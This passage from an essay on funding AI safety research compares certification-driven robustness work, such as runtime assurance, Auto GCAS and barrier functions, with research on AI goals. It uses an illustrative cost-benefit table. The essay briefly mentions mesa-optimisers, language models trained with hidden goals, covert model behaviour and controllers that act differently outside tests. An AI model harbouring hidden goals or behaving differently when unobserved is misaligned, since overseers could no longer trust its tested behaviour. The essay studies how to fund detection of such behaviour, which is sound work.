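Buck's objection is strong but not decisive, because academics have sometimes worked on goals without any thought of advanced AI. Leech's examples include inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. However, Leech considers two pieces of effective-altruist work from 2019 more significant than anything on his academic list. One is about mesa-optimisers, trained models that search for ways to reach an objective of their own, which may differ from the one they were trained on. Buck pointed out that the nine academic examples took two decades and those two took one year. This comparison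 favours focused work, although Leech chose the examples quickly and didn't survey the field.

### Substitutes and complements

Even a very large amount of robustness research may not make up for missing research on goals, because the two may be complements. Complements are each worth little without the other, like a car's engine and its wheels. Substitutes can replace each other, and their contributions add up. For example, two verifiers that check the same property are substitutes for most purposes.

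*When causes multiply* borrows a formula from economics for complements:

result = A × Rᵅ × Gᵝ

Here R could be the amount of research on robustness, G the amount on goals, and A everything else that matters. The exponent α is the percentage by which the result grows when R grows by 1%, and β is the same for G. The best split of a budget between R and G is then α to β.

Suppose both exponents are 0.5, A is 1, and the world spends 100 units on robustness and 1 unit on goals. The result is √(100 × 1) = 10. Doubling the spending on robustness raises it to √(200 × 1), or about 14. Doubling the spending on goals has the same effect but costs one extra unit instead of 100. If the result were the sum of the two amounts instead, an extra unit would raise it equally whichever kind of research it funded.

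One of the two pools of money here is small, so a modest donor could change the ratio between them a good deal and should probably put everything into the smaller pool. When both pools are huge, a small group of donors can hardly change the ratio, which is why a commenter on the post objected that this formula seldom matters for global problems.

Whether research on robustness and research on goals are substitutes or complements depends on the machine. A good ground-collision filter can substitute for knowing the goals of an aircraft's controller, but a delivery van that also writes to customers needs both kinds of research. As systems gain more ways to act, the two kinds become more like complements, and research funded for certification leaves more of the danger unaddressed.

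### Can research lead to rules?

In certification, a rule usually comes first and companies then look for ways to meet it. Critch thinks technical research can help most when it comes before the rule. He uses "governance demand" to mean social or political pressure to make AI produce or avoid certain large effects. Such a demand seldom becomes law unless it looks technically achievable. Companies can claim that nobody could meet it if the necessary method is ten years away, but that claim is harder to defend if the method is one year away, and harder still if it already exists. Critch therefore advises computer scientists to anticipate demands that will arise over the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions, without exaggerating how complete they are.

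The history of runtime assurance partly supports him. The first edition of ASTM F3269 came out in 2017. That was 19 years after the conference paper on Simplex and about three years after the US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS. The committee could describe a monitor, a switch and a backup because engineers had already built them. Taiwan's lawmakers could hardly have pressed for Auto GCAS after the F-16 crash if it had not already existed.

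F3269 mainly gives drone makers a way to win approval for controllers they couldn't otherwise certify. It doesn't force anyone to add a monitor. The standard shows that research can make a rule possible, but it is weaker evidence that research makes regulators stricter.

Authorities have also made demands that nobody knew how to test, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An aviation authority can do this because applicants have to wait for approval until they find a way to show they meet the demand. Nobody can make AI laboratories in the United States or Britain wait like this, so Critch's argument is more relevant to them than to aircraft makers.

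Regulators could make some demands of AI companies without any new research. They could require companies to document each step of training and submit to audits, much as makers of medical equipment already do. But a regulator who wanted a company to rule out hidden goals couldn't currently say what evidence would be enough. A reliable test for even one kind of hidden goal would be valuable both for what it found and because it would give the regulator something to require.

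### An estimate for two projects

Suppose a donor worried about advanced AI can fund one of two projects. The first is another paper on control barrier functions, with a better way to handle limits on a machine's commands. The second is a study in which one team trains language models to have hidden goals and another team tries to find them. Every number in this table is an illustrative assumption.

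| Assumption | Barrier function paper | Study of hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a useful new result | 50% | 20% |
| Delay avoided if it succeeds | 3 months | 2 years |
| Chance that the result matters for advanced AI | 5% | 20% |
| Value of having it a year earlier, if it matters | 100 points | 100 points |

Multiplying each column gives the expected value:

- Barrier function paper: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.6 points
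- Study of hidden goals: 0.2 × 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 8 points

The study's estimated value is about 13 times that of the barrier paper, although the study is much more likely to fail. To see which assumption matters most, we can change one at a time until the two projects are equal in value. The chance that the barrier paper matters for advanced AI would have to rise from 5% to 64%, which few people would believe. Even if the paper were certain to succeed, its value would only double. The study's chance of success would have to fall from 20% to 1.6%, which seems too pessimistic for a well-designed experiment.

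The delay is much easier to dispute. The study would lose its advantage over the barrier paper if AI companies would otherwise reach the same result eight weeks later. This is possible, since OpenAI has already worked with Apollo Research on covert behaviour by its models. The barrier paper would match the study if it saved a little over three years. The average new paper probably doesn't save that much time, but the 2014 paper that applied barrier functions to cruise control may have. The result therefore depends mostly on who else is about to do the same work.

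A donor who doubts that hidden goals will ever be a serious problem may put the chance that the study matters at 1%. The study's value would then fall to 0.4 points, and the barrier paper would rank higher.

The estimate leaves out the benefits to drivers, passengers and pilots. These could be large, since Auto GCAS alone has saved about one pilot a year. A donor who cares equally about road deaths should add these benefits to the first column. But carmakers, air forces and science agencies pay for such research because of these benefits, so one more donor speeds it up very little.

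### Will the demand come in time?

Aviation's joint standard on machine learning will have taken about seven years if it is published at the end of 2026 as planned, and it covers only models that don't change once in service. A committee that started writing a standard on hidden goals in 2027 and worked at the same speed would finish around 2034. It would also need reliable methods to base the standard on, which don't exist yet.

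Leech warns that the case for relying on academia depends very heavily on when very advanced AI arrives. If systems able to do great harm in pursuing their own goals arrive within five years, certification will have funded almost none of the research on those goals. If they take 30 years, there is time for methods, standards and a market for evidence to develop one after another.

The value of avoiding a delay also depends on when dangerous systems appear. Getting a result two years early is worth a great deal if they appear during those two years, but very little if they appear decades later, when everyone would have had the result anyway. Someone who expects slow progress should therefore give the study a lower score, while someone who expects fast progress should worry more about whether it finishes in time.

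Leech also expects the economic incentive to solve such problems to grow as AI becomes more capable, and expects ordinary legal liability to discourage every harm short of a catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence. Liability works reasonably well for cars because a crash leaves victims who can sue and a manufacturer who can pay. It is a much weaker deterrent against a disaster whose damages would exceed what any company could pay.

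EASA's latest draft covers reinforcement learning, which is an early sign of demand for evidence about goals. A landing controller rewarded only for touching down near the centre line might learn to hit the runway too hard. If an authority asked developers how they knew the rewards matched the intended function, it would create demand in aviation for research on reward design. But that question concerns wrong goals that show up in tests, and a controller that behaved differently outside tests could still pass.

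The strongest legal demand on general-purpose AI is probably the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. But the Act doesn't require them to get an authority's approval before they release a model. Some AI laboratories also ask their own staff for evidence about their models' goals, and this funds research now. This internal demand is less dependable than certification because a company can drop its own requirement when a competitor gets ahead.
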